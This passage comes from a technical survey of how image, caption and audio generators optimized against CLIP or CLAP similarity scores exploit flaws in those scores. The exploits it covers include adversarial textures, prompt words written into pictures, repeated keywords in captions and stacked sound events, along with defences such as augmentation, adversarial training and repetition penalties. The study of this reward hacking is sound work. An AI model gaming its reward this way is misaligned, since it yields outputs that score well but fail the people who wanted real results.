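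The toy calculation shows why one perturbation rarely survives all of these changes. The total of 0.24 depended on every pixel moving in the direction its own gradient indicates. After shifting or resizing, each pixel's adjustment reaches the encoder at a different position, where the gradient may point the other way. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, the contributions cancel as they do for random noise.

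An optimizer can still search for a perturbation that raises the average score. If the gradients of K copies with respect to the original pixels are unrelated, averaging shrinks the typical gradient by a factor of √K. The largest possible increase then falls from 0.24 to 0.24/√K, or 0.03 with 64 copies. A visible cat's ear raises the score of nearly every copy, so averaging barely reduces its contribution. Gradients of real copies are partly related, so the actual protection must be weaker than in this toy example.

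AugCLIP fixed the failures in both of Liu and colleagues' case studies. The fast gradient sign method no longer produced a spuriously high score, and optimization turned the dog into a cat. The first result is limited evidence because the method takes only one step, while a full optimization takes hundreds. The second is more convincing because it came from a full optimization in which the only change was the score used.

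Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched twelve prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, while the best competitor, a version of GLIDE guided by CLIP, averaged 3.3, even though the competitors' pictures were the best of five and VQGAN-CLIP's were not selected. The developers chose the prompts themselves and did not test a version of VQGAN-CLIP without altered copies, but the ratings show that optimizing a CLIP score can produce pictures that people accept as good matches.

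Altered copies did not remove every unwanted texture. Crowson and colleagues found that patches of it often remained, so they added a penalty on the latent code:

loss = CLIP loss + α × (1/N) Σ_i z_i²

The N numbers z_i make up the code, and α sets the strength of the penalty. α was reduced during the run. The penalty pushes low-information parts of the code toward zero. In the examples, it gave pictures a clearer structure.

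### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Instead of altering the picture, researchers can retrain CLIP so that small changes have less effect. This is called adversarial training. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad first search for a small change that makes a training picture match its own caption less well. They then update the image encoder so that the altered picture matches the caption again, and repeat this over many pictures:

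min over θ of Σ_(x,t) max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.5 of [ 1 − cos(u_θ(x + δ), v(t)) ]

Here x is an image, t is its caption and θ is the image encoder's weights. The text encoder stays frozen. The length of the whole change δ is limited to 1.5, or about 1/255 per value, so the image encoder trains only on practically invisible changes.

Gradients of ordinary CLIP look like meaningless speckle. After this training, the gradient for a prompt looks more like what the prompt describes, so following it changes the picture in ways people can recognize. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) offers the plausible hypothesis that the training suppresses features that tiny changes can switch on or off. The features that remain are more likely to be ones people also use.

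To test the retrained encoder, Ganz and Elad used it in CLIPDraw to generate drawings for 100 prompts. They then used two other CLIP models to identify each drawing's prompt from among the 100, where random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

| Encoder that guided the drawing | Altered copies | Correct, ConvNeXt model | Correct, ViT-H/14 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
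| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without altered copies, drawings guided by ordinary CLIP scored highly because of quirks in that one encoder, and other CLIP models could barely match them to their prompts. This is also an argument for using ensembles of CLIP models. Altered copies helped more than the retrained encoder did. Using both gave the best results, although one of the two CLIP models used for evaluation showed almost no further benefit. These two models could share weaknesses with the encoder that guided the drawings, so their scores are weaker evidence than human ratings.

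To train CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad (2024) start from random pixels and follow the current encoder's gradient to make pictures that it scores highly for a caption. They then train the encoder to score these pictures lower than the real picture for that caption. This method adds optimized pictures, which ordinary CLIP training lacks, and makes new ones as the encoder changes.

CLIP-JEM made the attack described earlier much less effective. Changes of 2/255 had raised the ordinary CLIP score of unedited pictures by 0.081. Under CLIP-JEM, they raised the score by only 0.006, from 0.181 to 0.187. CLIP-JEM gives lower scores in general, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the increase. Ganz and Elad also attacked the correctly edited pictures to lower their scores. Those pictures then scored 0.205 under ordinary CLIP, below both the unedited pictures and the noise. Under CLIP-JEM,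 they scored 0.195 and still ranked first, but their lead over the unedited pictures shrank from 0.021 to 0.009.

Pictures made directly from CLIP-JEM's gradients were also more realistic than CLIPAG's. Ganz and Elad measured this with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. With encoders of the same size, CLIP-JEM scored 26.7 without altered copies, while CLIPAG scored 82.0 without them and 47.6 with them.

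Croce and colleagues trained their encoders on changes of up to 4/255 per value. In one version, the training keeps the embedding of an altered picture close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave to the unaltered picture:

min over φ of max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The retraining needs no captions, and the new image encoder still works with CLIP's old text encoder. When a grey image was changed to maximize its similarity to the embedding of a photograph, the result was adversarial noise with ordinary CLIP but a picture of the right content with the retrained encoder.

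They also measured how often the encoders agreed with people. Each test shows a reference picture and two others, and the encoder has to choose the one that people found more similar to the reference. On NIGHTS, a collection of these tests, retraining one encoder raised its accuracy from 87.2% to 90.6%. When they altered the reference picture by up to 4/255 to cause mistakes, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary encoder and 74.3% for the retrained one. On a second collection, BAPPS, the retrained encoder's accuracy under attack was 19.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

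The retrained encoders were less accurate at ordinary image classification, so a developer who uses them to get safer gradients loses some of CLIP's knowledge. Large enough changes to an image also still made them fail completely. A generator trained on the score is not limited to changes of 4/255, so resistance to small changes does not guarantee that the reward will stay sound over a long optimization.

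### Content that survives cropping

Both defences remove score gains that depend on fragile patterns, but neither checks whether the remaining pattern matches the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a leopard" and the picture shows a sofa covered in leopard print. The spots are visible in almost every crop and survive a flip, a change of colour and any small change to the pixels. If CLIP gives the sofa too high a score, AugCLIP and a retrained encoder may well do the same.

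In Ganz and Elad's comparison, CLIPAG with altered copies produced pictures that scored higher than CLIP-JEM's on similarity to their prompts (0.334 against 0.317, measured by a separate CLIP model) but had a much worse FID. Ganz and Elad attribute this to the altered copies, which they think lead to unrealistic pictures that match the text very well. The copies were a precaution against adversarial textures, but here they may have helped to exaggerate the similarity score in another way.

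Some details in a prompt barely affect CLIP's score. On a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and properties, the largest CLIP-JEM model was better than Stable Diffusion 2 at giving objects the right colours, scoring 0.57 to Stable Diffusion 2's 0.51. It was worse on spatial relations, such as which object is on the left, scoring 0.08 to 0.13. Ganz and Elad attribute this to a known weakness of CLIP. If images of a cat to the left of a dog and a cat to the right of it get nearly the same score, the gradient contains almost no information about where to put the cat, even if the encoder is robust to small changes in the image.

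## Written prompt words and repeated keywords

If a generator raises its CLIP score by writing the prompt's words into the picture, averaging the score over cropped, shifted and recoloured copies removes little of the gain, because the words stay legible in most copies. People can easily spot this exploit because they can read the words.

Writing a prompt's words in an image can raise its CLIP similarity because CLIP confuses written words with the things they name. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) shows a photograph of a dog that CLIP classified as a mouse when it included a yellow tag with the word "mouse". Researchers call such misleading labels typographic attacks. When Azuma and Matsui wrote wrong class names on the images in ten standard test datasets, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.6%.

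### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the cause in the training data. They used software that finds and reads text in images to study LAION-2B, a collection of nearly 2 billion web images with captions. About 55% of the images contained text, and in about 61% of those, at least one word of the text also appeared in the caption. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% counting near matches to allow for reading errors. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat text from the image parrot captions. Images with such captions include book covers, posters, advertisements and slides, and they dominated the 5% of the collection with the highest CLIP scores.

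Contrastive training encourages this shortcut. When the caption of a book cover repeats the title, the model can pick the right caption by matching the letters, without using the picture on the cover.

Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the images and scored them again with OpenAI's CLIP to find out how much the text contributes to the score.

| Image | Mean similarity to its caption |
|---|---|
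| Contains no text | 0.322 |
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Contains text, words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Contains text, randomly chosen areas painted over | 0.334 |

Painting over random areas barely changed the score, so the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the image. Some images scored higher without their text, for instance when the text was unrelated to the caption, such as a watermark or a name on a bag. Large lettering did not usually score higher than small lettering, so a generator could benefit without filling the picture with words.

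Lin and colleagues also made images that contained only one word on a plain background. OpenAI's CLIP gave these an average similarity of 0.317 with the word, almost as high as the 0.322 for text-free LAION images and their captions. LAION had kept only pairs that scored at least 0.28, so the word images scored about as high as images already selected for matching their captions.

The filter may also have made the problem worse. It used OpenAI's CLIP, so if that model favors matching text, the filter would have brought more parrot captions into LAION-2B. OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, gave the single-word images an average of 0.368. Conceptual 12M, a smaller collection whose creators used rules instead of CLIP scores, has about half as much overlap between captions and text in images. These comparisons fit the explanation, but the models and collections differ in other ways.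 OpenAI's CLIP learned from a different set of images, so LAION-2B is only indirect evidence about the source of that model's bias.

In more direct experiments, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on samples of 12 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B and tested how well the models recognized objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy, ResNet-50 encoder | Accuracy, ViT-B encoder |
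|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The models trained only on images with text gave the highest scores to single-word images. Text in the training images barely reduced accuracy unless the captions repeated it. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, a ResNet-50 model reached 20.4% accuracy after training on a random sample, 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption shared a word with it, and 1.2% when every caption word appeared in the image.

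Selecting training data by CLIP score can favor worse data. Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in the images and grouped the image-caption pairs by how much the score changed. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had originally averaged 0.376, but a model trained on them reached 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose had originally averaged 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1%.

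Training CLIP on images without visible text removes much of the bias. Lin and colleagues discarded every LAION-2B image in which their software found text, kept 107 million of the better remaining pairs and trained a new CLIP model on them. Its average similarity for images of a single word was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but OpenAI trained on almost four times as many pairs, so the filter may not have caused the difference.

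A developer who wants a generator to produce readable signs might want to keep some of the bias. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another model of images and text, on images with and without text. Training on images with text raised its accuracy on questions about writing in pictures from 13.7% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 71.2% to 68.9%.

### Prompt words in generated pictures

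Azuma and Matsui used the generator VQGAN-CLIP to make pictures from short prompts. The pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower" showed the right thing but also contained the written word. The lettering appeared even though VQGAN-CLIP scores many altered copies of the picture at each step.

These pictures still matched their prompts, so they show a mild form of the exploit, in which unwanted words appear next to the right object. There are too few samples to tell how often VQGAN-CLIP writes out its prompts.

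Azuma and Matsui wanted to make CLIP less sensitive to writing without changing the model. They learned a single new word embedding, called the Defense-Prefix, which goes in front of the class name in a prompt. Each training step works like this:

1. A program writes a wrong class name on a photograph, for instance "bird" on a picture of a dog.
2. CLIP classifies the altered photograph, with the prefix in front of every class name.
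3. CLIP classifies the original photograph twice, with and without the prefix.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the prefix to make "dog" more probable for the altered photograph and to keep the two classifications of the original photograph similar.

The loss is

loss = −ln p_prefix(correct class | altered photo) + 3 × KL(p_plain ‖ p_prefix)

where the KL divergence compares the class probabilities for the original photograph. Without this second term, the prefix lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 61.6% to 55.4%. With it, accuracy was 60.9%.

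The prefix raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong class names from 34.6% to 44.2%, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost to the writing. It helped more on photographs of real objects with misleading labels attached, where accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%.

When Azuma and Matsui added the prefix to VQGAN-CLIP's prompts, the pictures contained strings of nonsense letters instead of the prompt's words. This may be because they had trained the prefix only on correctly spelled class names, so other letter shapes could still raise the score. A developer who searched the new pictures only for the prompt's words might have concluded that the problem was gone.

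In *GRPO-Guard*, lettering also came to dominate a newer generator's images, but that case is not evidence about CLIP because the generator's developers had trained it to render text. The equivalent exploit in an audio generator would be a voice speaking the prompt.

### Why repetition can pay

Repeating keywords can also raise a score that depends mainly on which concepts are present. As a toy example, suppose a caption's embedding counts how often the caption mentions each concept. A picture of very rusty scissors has the embedding (3, 1), with 3 for "rusty" and 1 for "scissors". The caption "rusty scissors" has the embedding (1, 1), and its cosine with the picture is 4/(√10 × √2), or 0.89. Repeating the whole caption gives (2, 2) and the same cosine, because the cosine ignores the length of a vector. The caption "rusty rusty rusty scissors" gives (3, 1) and a cosine of 1, the maximum.

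CLIP's text encoder is a neural network and does more than count words, but the toy example shows that repetition need not lower a cosine score, and that repeating the most prominent concept can raise it.

The clearest evidence comes from captioners, models that write a description of a given image or sound. The image or sound is fixed and the optimizer changes the text, but the similarity score is the same one used for generators.

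### Captioners trained on CLIP

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner to imitate human captions, then trained it further with CLIPScore as the reward. The average CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, while CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. A caption for a picture of parked planes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Cho and colleagues explain that CLIP was not trained to model language, so its score does little to reward correct grammar.

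The fall in CIDEr exaggerates the damage, because the captions also contained correct details that the human captions left out. On a separate test, the CLIP-trained captions included 20.8% of the words people had used to describe the background, up from 11.6% before CLIP training. The captioner had become better at naming what was in the picture, but its sentences had got worse. Counting matching words can't detect bad sentences, since a list of keywords would also score well.

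The researchers then added a reward for grammar. They took human captions and randomly repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words, then trained an addition to CLIP's text encoder to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. The new reward was 2 × CLIPScore + g, where g is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and CLIPScore was 0.793, still above its starting value. In comparisons with a captioner trained on CIDEr, people preferred the new captions 51% of the time and the other captioner's 31% of the time.

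In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) counted the repetitions in captions from models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on CLIPScore and with their own method, DiCO, using different image encoders for the captioner's input.

| Image encoder | Training method | CLIPScore | Repeated words per caption | Captions classified as grammatical |
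|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Reinforcement learning | 0.804 | 11.8 | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | DiCO | 0.815 | 1.6 | 96.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.865 | 8.8 | 2.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | DiCO | 0.837 | 1.7 | 95.4% |

With the ResNet-50 encoder, DiCO achieved a higher CLIPScore and far fewer repetitions, so a captioner can score well without repeating itself. But with ViT-L/14, the ungrammatical captions scored higher, and a developer who looked only at CLIPScore would have chosen them.

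DiCO is a variant of DPO. It generates five captions per image, treats the one with the highest CLIPScore as the winner and raises its probability relative to the other four, with each probability measured against the original captioner's. Unlike ordinary DPO, it gives more weight to losing captions with lower scores. With its default settings, a losing caption that scores 0.01 lower than another losing caption gets about 20 times the weight. The comparison both changes the loss and adds a constraint that keeps the model close to the original captioner, so it can't show which change prevented the repetition.

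Training on PAC-S, a CLIP-type score designed to agree better with human judgement, reduced the repetition but did not end it. One caption produced after reinforcement learning began "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors".

### Likelihood rewards in ESPER

An earlier system, ESPER, had safeguards against this kind of text from the start. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP to teach the language model GPT-2 to describe images without paired captions. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a small network that turns an image's CLIP embedding into ten vectors, which GPT-2 receives as if they were the start of a text. The reward was 50 × cosine − 10, so each increase of 0.02 in the cosine added one point.

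Yu and colleagues expected that training might find incoherent texts with high CLIP scores, and they added three terms to prevent it. One was a KL penalty that kept the output close to the original language model. Another used the text's likelihood without the image. It penalized any token, meaning a word or part of a word, whose negative log-likelihood under a text-only language model exceeded

70 / (number of tokens in the text)

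In a text of 20 tokens, the limit is 3.5 nats, so the penalty applies to tokens with a probability below about 3%. In a text of 40 tokens, that threshold rises to about 17%. The rule is stricter for longer texts, which should make it harder to pad a caption with unlikely keywords.

Likelihood does not prevent repetition, however. Yu and colleagues note in the published version, *Fusing Pre-trained Language Models with Multimodal Prompts through Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that language models often give repeated phrases too high a probability. If a caption repeats "rusty" six times, GPT-2 may therefore give the later repeats a high probability. The third term separately penalized repeated words and repeated sequences of two or three words.

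A version of ESPER whose language model was trained on human captions, without the matching images, reached a CIDEr of 78.2. The earlier CLIP-trained captioner scored 11.2, but the two systems differ in so many ways that we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra rewards helped.

### A repetition penalty for CLAP

Audio captioners trained on CLAP have the same problem. Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, used a simple penalty:

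penalty = 0.1 × (number of words − number of different words)

During training, the captioner samples a caption, and CLAP scores it against the sound. The reward is the improvement over a baseline caption after subtracting the penalty:

reward = max(0, sampled score − baseline score − penalty)

Ahn and colleagues compute this reward once with the captioner's own most likely caption as the baseline and once with a human caption, then average the results. Because the reward can't be negative, a repetitive caption gets zero from this term, but training does not actively lower its probability.

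The penalty is large for a similarity score. Repeating a single word, even "a", cancels an improvement of 0.1, so "A dog barks and a man speaks" would lose as much as a caption that needlessly repeated "dog" once.

A second reward came from the language model Llama 3, which rated captions on naturalness, grammar, relevance, diversity and detail. This reward was weighted at 0.7 and the CLAP reward at 0.3, and the total was clipped to between −2 and 2. The parts were tested on AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds.

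| Training | Fluency error rate | Similarity in meaning to human captions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human captions only | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| CLAP reward alone | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| CLAP reward with repetition penalty | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 reward alone | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| CLAP reward with penalty, plus Llama 3 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The repetition penalty made by far the largest difference, cutting the error rate to about a tenth. Llama 3's ratings brought it close to that of the captioner trained only on human captions. Ahn and colleagues did not test the clipping separately, but it can't have done much to limit exploits of CLAP. Two cosines differ by at most 2, so with a weight of 0.3 the CLAP reward can contribute at most 0.6, while the clipping allows the total to reach 2.

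The captioner that had only imitated people still scored slightly better on the automatic measures. Human listeners rated how well the captions matched the sound at 3.8 out of 5 for the full system and 3.6 for the other, but these ratings cover only 20 clips, and the difference is within the reported margins of error. Ahn and colleagues also do not report CLAP scores or count repeated words, so the table shows worse captions but not how much they raised the captioner's CLAP score.

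Rewards other than embedding scores also lead to repetition. Ahn and colleagues also trained a captioner on Clotho, another collection of captioned sounds, with CIDEr as the reward. The captioner wrote "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background". Human captions in Clotho often contain the phrase "in the background".

Counting words also detects only exact repeats, so a captioner could write "dog", "hound" and "canine" without penalty, and CLAP might still reward all three.

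### Repeated objects in pictures

The same reasoning applies to pictures, though this is an inference from how the score works. If CLIP scores three dogs the same as one for the prompt "a dog", training on that score does not discourage the extra two. If more dogs bring the picture's embedding closer to "dog", training may add them. Hong and colleagues found duplicated objects in generated pictures, but with other rewards, so their examples do not show that CLIP similarity causes duplication.

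A repetition penalty would also be harder to write for pictures. A program can count the words in a caption exactly, but counting the dogs in a picture requires an object detector, which makes mistakes and gives the generator another score to exploit. The right number of dogs also depends on the prompt, since "a dog" should produce one and "a dog show" many.

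## Stacked sound events and other sounds that CLAP overrates

For the prompt "a dog barks, then a siren passes", a clip that plays both sounds throughout could get a higher CLAP score than one that follows the prompt. CLAP turns the whole clip into one vector, and the order of events has little effect on that vector.

### A dog, a siren and some background

In a toy version of CLAP, the dog, the siren and the background noise have the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). CLAP averages these over the clip. The prompt names the dog and the siren, and the word "then" adds nothing, so the prompt's embedding is (1, 1, 0).

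A correct clip with equal parts dog, siren and background has an embedding that points along (1, 1, 1). Its cosine with the prompt is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (√3 × √2) = 2/√6 ≈ 0.82

A clip of both events throughout, with no background, points along (1, 1, 0) and scores 1.

| Clip | Direction of its embedding | Cosine with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, then siren, then background, a third each | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
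| Siren, then dog, then background, a third each | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
| One second of barking, six of siren, three of background | (1, 6, 3) | 0.73 |
| Dog for the first half, siren for the second | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Dog and siren together throughout | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The toy score doesn't depend on the order of sounds, and background noise and unequal durations lower it. A clip that switches from dog to siren halfway through scores 1, the same as a stacked clip. But a bark is short, a passing siren is long, and most real scenes have quiet moments. Playing all the sounds at once removes the quiet moments and evens out the durations, and the generator doesn't have to time anything.

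Stacking has a further advantage when CLAP processes only part of the clip. *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that CLAP models accept a fixed length of audio, from 5 to 10 seconds depending on the model, so a program has to cut or sample anything longer. Suppose a ten-second clip has five seconds of a dog followed by five of a siren, and the model takes a random five-second piece. The toy score is 0.71 if the piece contains only one of the sounds, and about 0.88 on average. A stacked clip, with both sounds playing together throughout, scores 1 wherever the cut falls. Guo and colleagues avoided random cuts by averaging the embeddings of overlapping windows, which brings the correct sequence back to 1 in the toy example.

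In real CLAP models, the audio encoder is a neural network, so the embedding of two simultaneous sounds need not be the sum of their separate embeddings, and a loud siren may drown out the dog. Some encoders do average evenly over time at the last stage. *SCLAP* (2026) compares this uniform pooling with learned weights that count some moments more than others. On a search task with long recordings, the learned weights raised the mean average precision, a measure of how high the right results rank, from 21.5 to 24.8. This suggests that uniform pooling loses some useful information, but not that it favors stacked clips.

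### What CLAP picks up from a clip

Guo and colleagues tested how well CLAP judges captions. For their first benchmark, three people chose the better of two captions for each sound, and the researchers kept 2,496 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed. The best CLAP model's F1 score, a measure of correct choices, was 70 out of 100. In the second benchmark, a language model replaced one noun in a caption with a wrong one, and the best CLAP model scored 88. CLAP therefore seems better at detecting a wrong noun in a caption than at choosing between two plausible descriptions.

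Guo and colleagues concluded from the errors that CLAP models often follow the dominant events and miss fine details such as quiet background sounds. They also found that CLAP can give high scores to broken sentences that mention the right sounds. These findings fit the toy's assumption that the named events matter most. However, if CLAP largely ignores quiet background, a correct clip should lose less than the 0.18 it loses in the toy, so stacking should have a smaller advantage.

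Two other papers describe similar errors. *EnCLAP++* (2024) reports that a captioner without a moment-by-moment representation of the sound tended to describe the most prominent event and miss the others, and attributes this to using a single vector for the whole clip. *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?* (2024) examined 100 searches in which CLAP had failed to find the right clip for a reworded description. CLAP often returned a clip containing one sound named in the description, such as wind noise, although the clip as a whole meant something different. Because only failed searches were examined, they show that this type of error occurs but not how common it is.

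The evidence on the order of sounds is more direct. *T2A-Feedback* (2025) reports that the CLAP score of a whole sentence is not sensitive to the timing it describes. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, tested this for music. They made 300 pairs of recordings that differed only in which of two instruments entered first, with the other silent for the first five seconds. For each recording, a model had to score the correct description, "A enters before B" or "B enters before A", higher than the other. Four CLAP-type models were right between 49.7% and 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

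Part of the problem is in the text encoder. When Cheng and Lerch swapped the instruments in captions, which changes the meaning but keeps every word, the captions' embeddings moved by a median cosine distance of only 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model. Replacing words with synonyms, which keeps the meaning, moved them by 0.062 to 0.122. Two captions at a cosine distance of 0.03 can still differ by up to √(2 × 0.03), or 0.24, in their similarity to the same sound, so such small distances don't rule out a useful difference in score. The test with real recordings is therefore stronger evidence, because it shows that the models didn't use whatever difference remained.

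None of these studies measured or reported stacking in a generator optimized for CLAP. Stacking is an inference from how the score works, supported by evidence that CLAP-type models respond to named events but barely to their order. A developer could test for it by generating clips for prompts with a stated order, before and after optimization, and measuring how much the events overlap. Checking only which event starts first would miss this overlap. *T2A-Feedback* scores the order of events by their starting times, so a clip in which the dog starts half a second before the siren and both continue to the end would get full marks.

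### Searching a synthesizer for high scores

Researchers have optimized CLAP scores directly by searching for the settings of a synthesizer. Cherep, Singh and Shand (2024), in *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming*, built a system called CTAG around a synthesizer with 78 adjustable parameters. For each prompt, the search runs like this:

1. The program starts with a population of random settings.
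2. The synthesizer turns each one into a two-second sound.
3. CLAP scores every sound against the prompt.
4. An evolution strategy uses the scores to propose new settings, and the cycle repeats up to 300 times.

The search uses no gradients because Cherep and colleagues found the synthesizer's gradients too unstable. They compared CTAG with AudioGen and AudioLDM, two neural generators that create sounds from text without this search. The prompts were 50 sound categories from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings. For ten of the categories, ten listeners heard 20 sounds from each system and chose each sound's category from a list of ten.

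| System | Mean CLAP similarity, 50 categories | Correct, sound classifier | Correct, listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 0.249 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| AudioLDM | 0.166 | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| CTAG | 0.573 | 26.2% | 56.0% |

Listeners recognized CTAG's sounds more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so many of the sounds do resemble what the prompt names. But they recognized AudioGen's sounds slightly more often, a difference that could easily be chance, even though CTAG's CLAP similarity was more than twice AudioGen's. The classifier, trained on real recordings, did much worse on CTAG's sounds than on AudioGen's. On a scale from 1 (realistic portrayal) to 5 (artistic interpretation), listeners rated CTAG's sounds 3.54 and AudioGen's 2.32.

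Cherep and colleagues also scored real recordings with the same CLAP model. Recordings from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds in 50 classes, had an average similarity of 0.416 with their class names. CTAG's sounds averaged 0.585, which is 1.2 standard deviations higher. If the real recordings' scores follow a bell curve, about one in nine would be at least that high.

A sound can score above the average for real recordings without being wrong. A real recording of a dog may also contain wind, traffic or silence, while a synthesizer can produce only the bark. In the toy example above, removing the background raised the score from 0.82 to 1 without adding anything false. Cherep and colleagues found that the synthesized sounds often exaggerate aspects of the prompt, but an exaggerated sound can still be recognizable, as a caricature is.

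A high CLAP score also doesn't prove that a sound matches its text. CTAG selects its sounds for their scores, but listeners choosing from only ten options failed to identify 44% of those they heard. Some of these failures may come from ambiguous categories such as "truck air brake" rather than from exploits of CLAP.

The newest version of this search reaches even higher scores. In *CTAG-FX*, Jo and Choi (2026) ran the original CTAG on ten prompts, and 300 iterations raised the mean similarity from 0.14 to 0.62. They then started half of the population from earlier results. A language model rewrote the prompt, the program searched 67 saved synthesizer settings for those with similar descriptions, and CLAP picked the best. With these starting points, the mean similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

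Jo and Choi conclude that the improvement came mainly from the better starting points, because both searches gained about the same amount, 0.47 and 0.46. The language model rewrites the prompt to suit CLAP, so if the sounds were scored against the rewritten prompt, part of the increase could also come from easier wording rather than better sounds.

Jo and Choi do not say which CLAP checkpoint (set of trained weights) they used, so the 0.416 for real recordings is not a reliable baseline for their scores. They plan a listening study but have no results yet for these sounds, and they caution that similar embeddings do not establish that people would hear a match. A mean of 0.75 shows that the search optimizes very well, but not whether the sounds at 0.75 are better than those at 0.62.

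Neither system provides much evidence about stacked sound events. Cherep and colleagues designed CTAG for brief, unmixed sounds, and its synthesizer has no natural way to play a dog and a siren as separate events. The synthesizer also has only 78 parameters, which may keep the search away from barely audible changes, the audio counterpart of adversarial textures in images, although neither study tested this.

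### Subtracting similarity to a bad sound

Ki, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FxSearcher*, tried to prevent some wrong high scores by adding a second description to the objective. Their system edits an existing recording to fit a prompt by adjusting a chain of six audio effects, including distortion, pitch shift and reverb. They found that optimizing similarity to the prompt alone often made the sound overprocessed, so they changed the score to

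score = cos(u, v_target) − cos(u, v_bad)

Here u is the embedding of the edited sound, v_target is the embedding of the prompt, and v_bad is the embedding of "A harsh, distorted, muddy, unclear, oversaturated, unpleasant sound". The effect settings are chosen by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on them. For at most 100 rounds, it tries the most promising settings and updates the model.

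Subtraction lowered the average similarity to the prompt from 0.482 to 0.456. Sixteen listeners rated how well the sound matched the text on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average rating rose from 2.99 to 3.47. Speech also became easier to understand, with a speech recognizer's word error rate falling from 53.0% to 37.5%. This is one of the clearest cases of people rating the match higher while CLAP similarity fell, because only the objective changed between the two versions. However, Ki and colleagues don't report a margin of error for the ratings.

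They also compared FxSearcher with LLM2FX, which uses a language model to choose the settings without the recording as input, and Text2FX, which adjusts them by following the gradient of the CLAP score.

| Method | CLAP similarity, speech | Listener rating, speech | CLAP similarity, instruments | Listener rating, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2FX | 0.232 | 1.77 | 0.341 | 2.70 |
| Text2FX | 0.527 | 2.28 | 0.561 | 3.19 |
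| FxSearcher | 0.447 | 3.48 | 0.464 | 3.46 |

Ratings were lowest at the lowest CLAP similarity but did not peak at the highest. Ki and colleagues observe that the link between CLAP similarity and human preference weakens at high scores, as one would expect from overoptimization. The comparison with Text2FX doesn't isolate why listeners preferred FxSearcher. Text2FX can use only effects with a gradient, such as equalizers and reverb, so FxSearcher's wider choice of effects may be part of the reason.

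Subtraction could help partly because, if a sound's similarity to every text is too high by 0.1, the excess appears in both terms and cancels. An optimizer therefore gains only from a sound that CLAP places closer to the prompt than to the bad description, not from one that CLAP overrates in general. But the second term is also a CLAP score, so an optimizer can exploit its flaws too, by finding a sound that people find harsh but that is far from "harsh" in CLAP's embedding space.

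The method also depends on CLAP detecting bad sound. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) describes the findings on this as mixed. Text2FX relies on CLAP embeddings to capture fine acoustic detail, while another study argues that they fail to measure noise or reverberation. The improvement in FxSearcher suggests that CLAP detected at least some of the damage.

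Subtraction may work badly when the prompt asks for an unpleasant sound. For "a harsh, distorted voice on a broken radio", the prompt and the description of bad sound have similar embeddings, so the terms largely cancel and the requested edit may earn little or no reward. A developer would need a different description of bad sound for such prompts.

### Spoken prompt words

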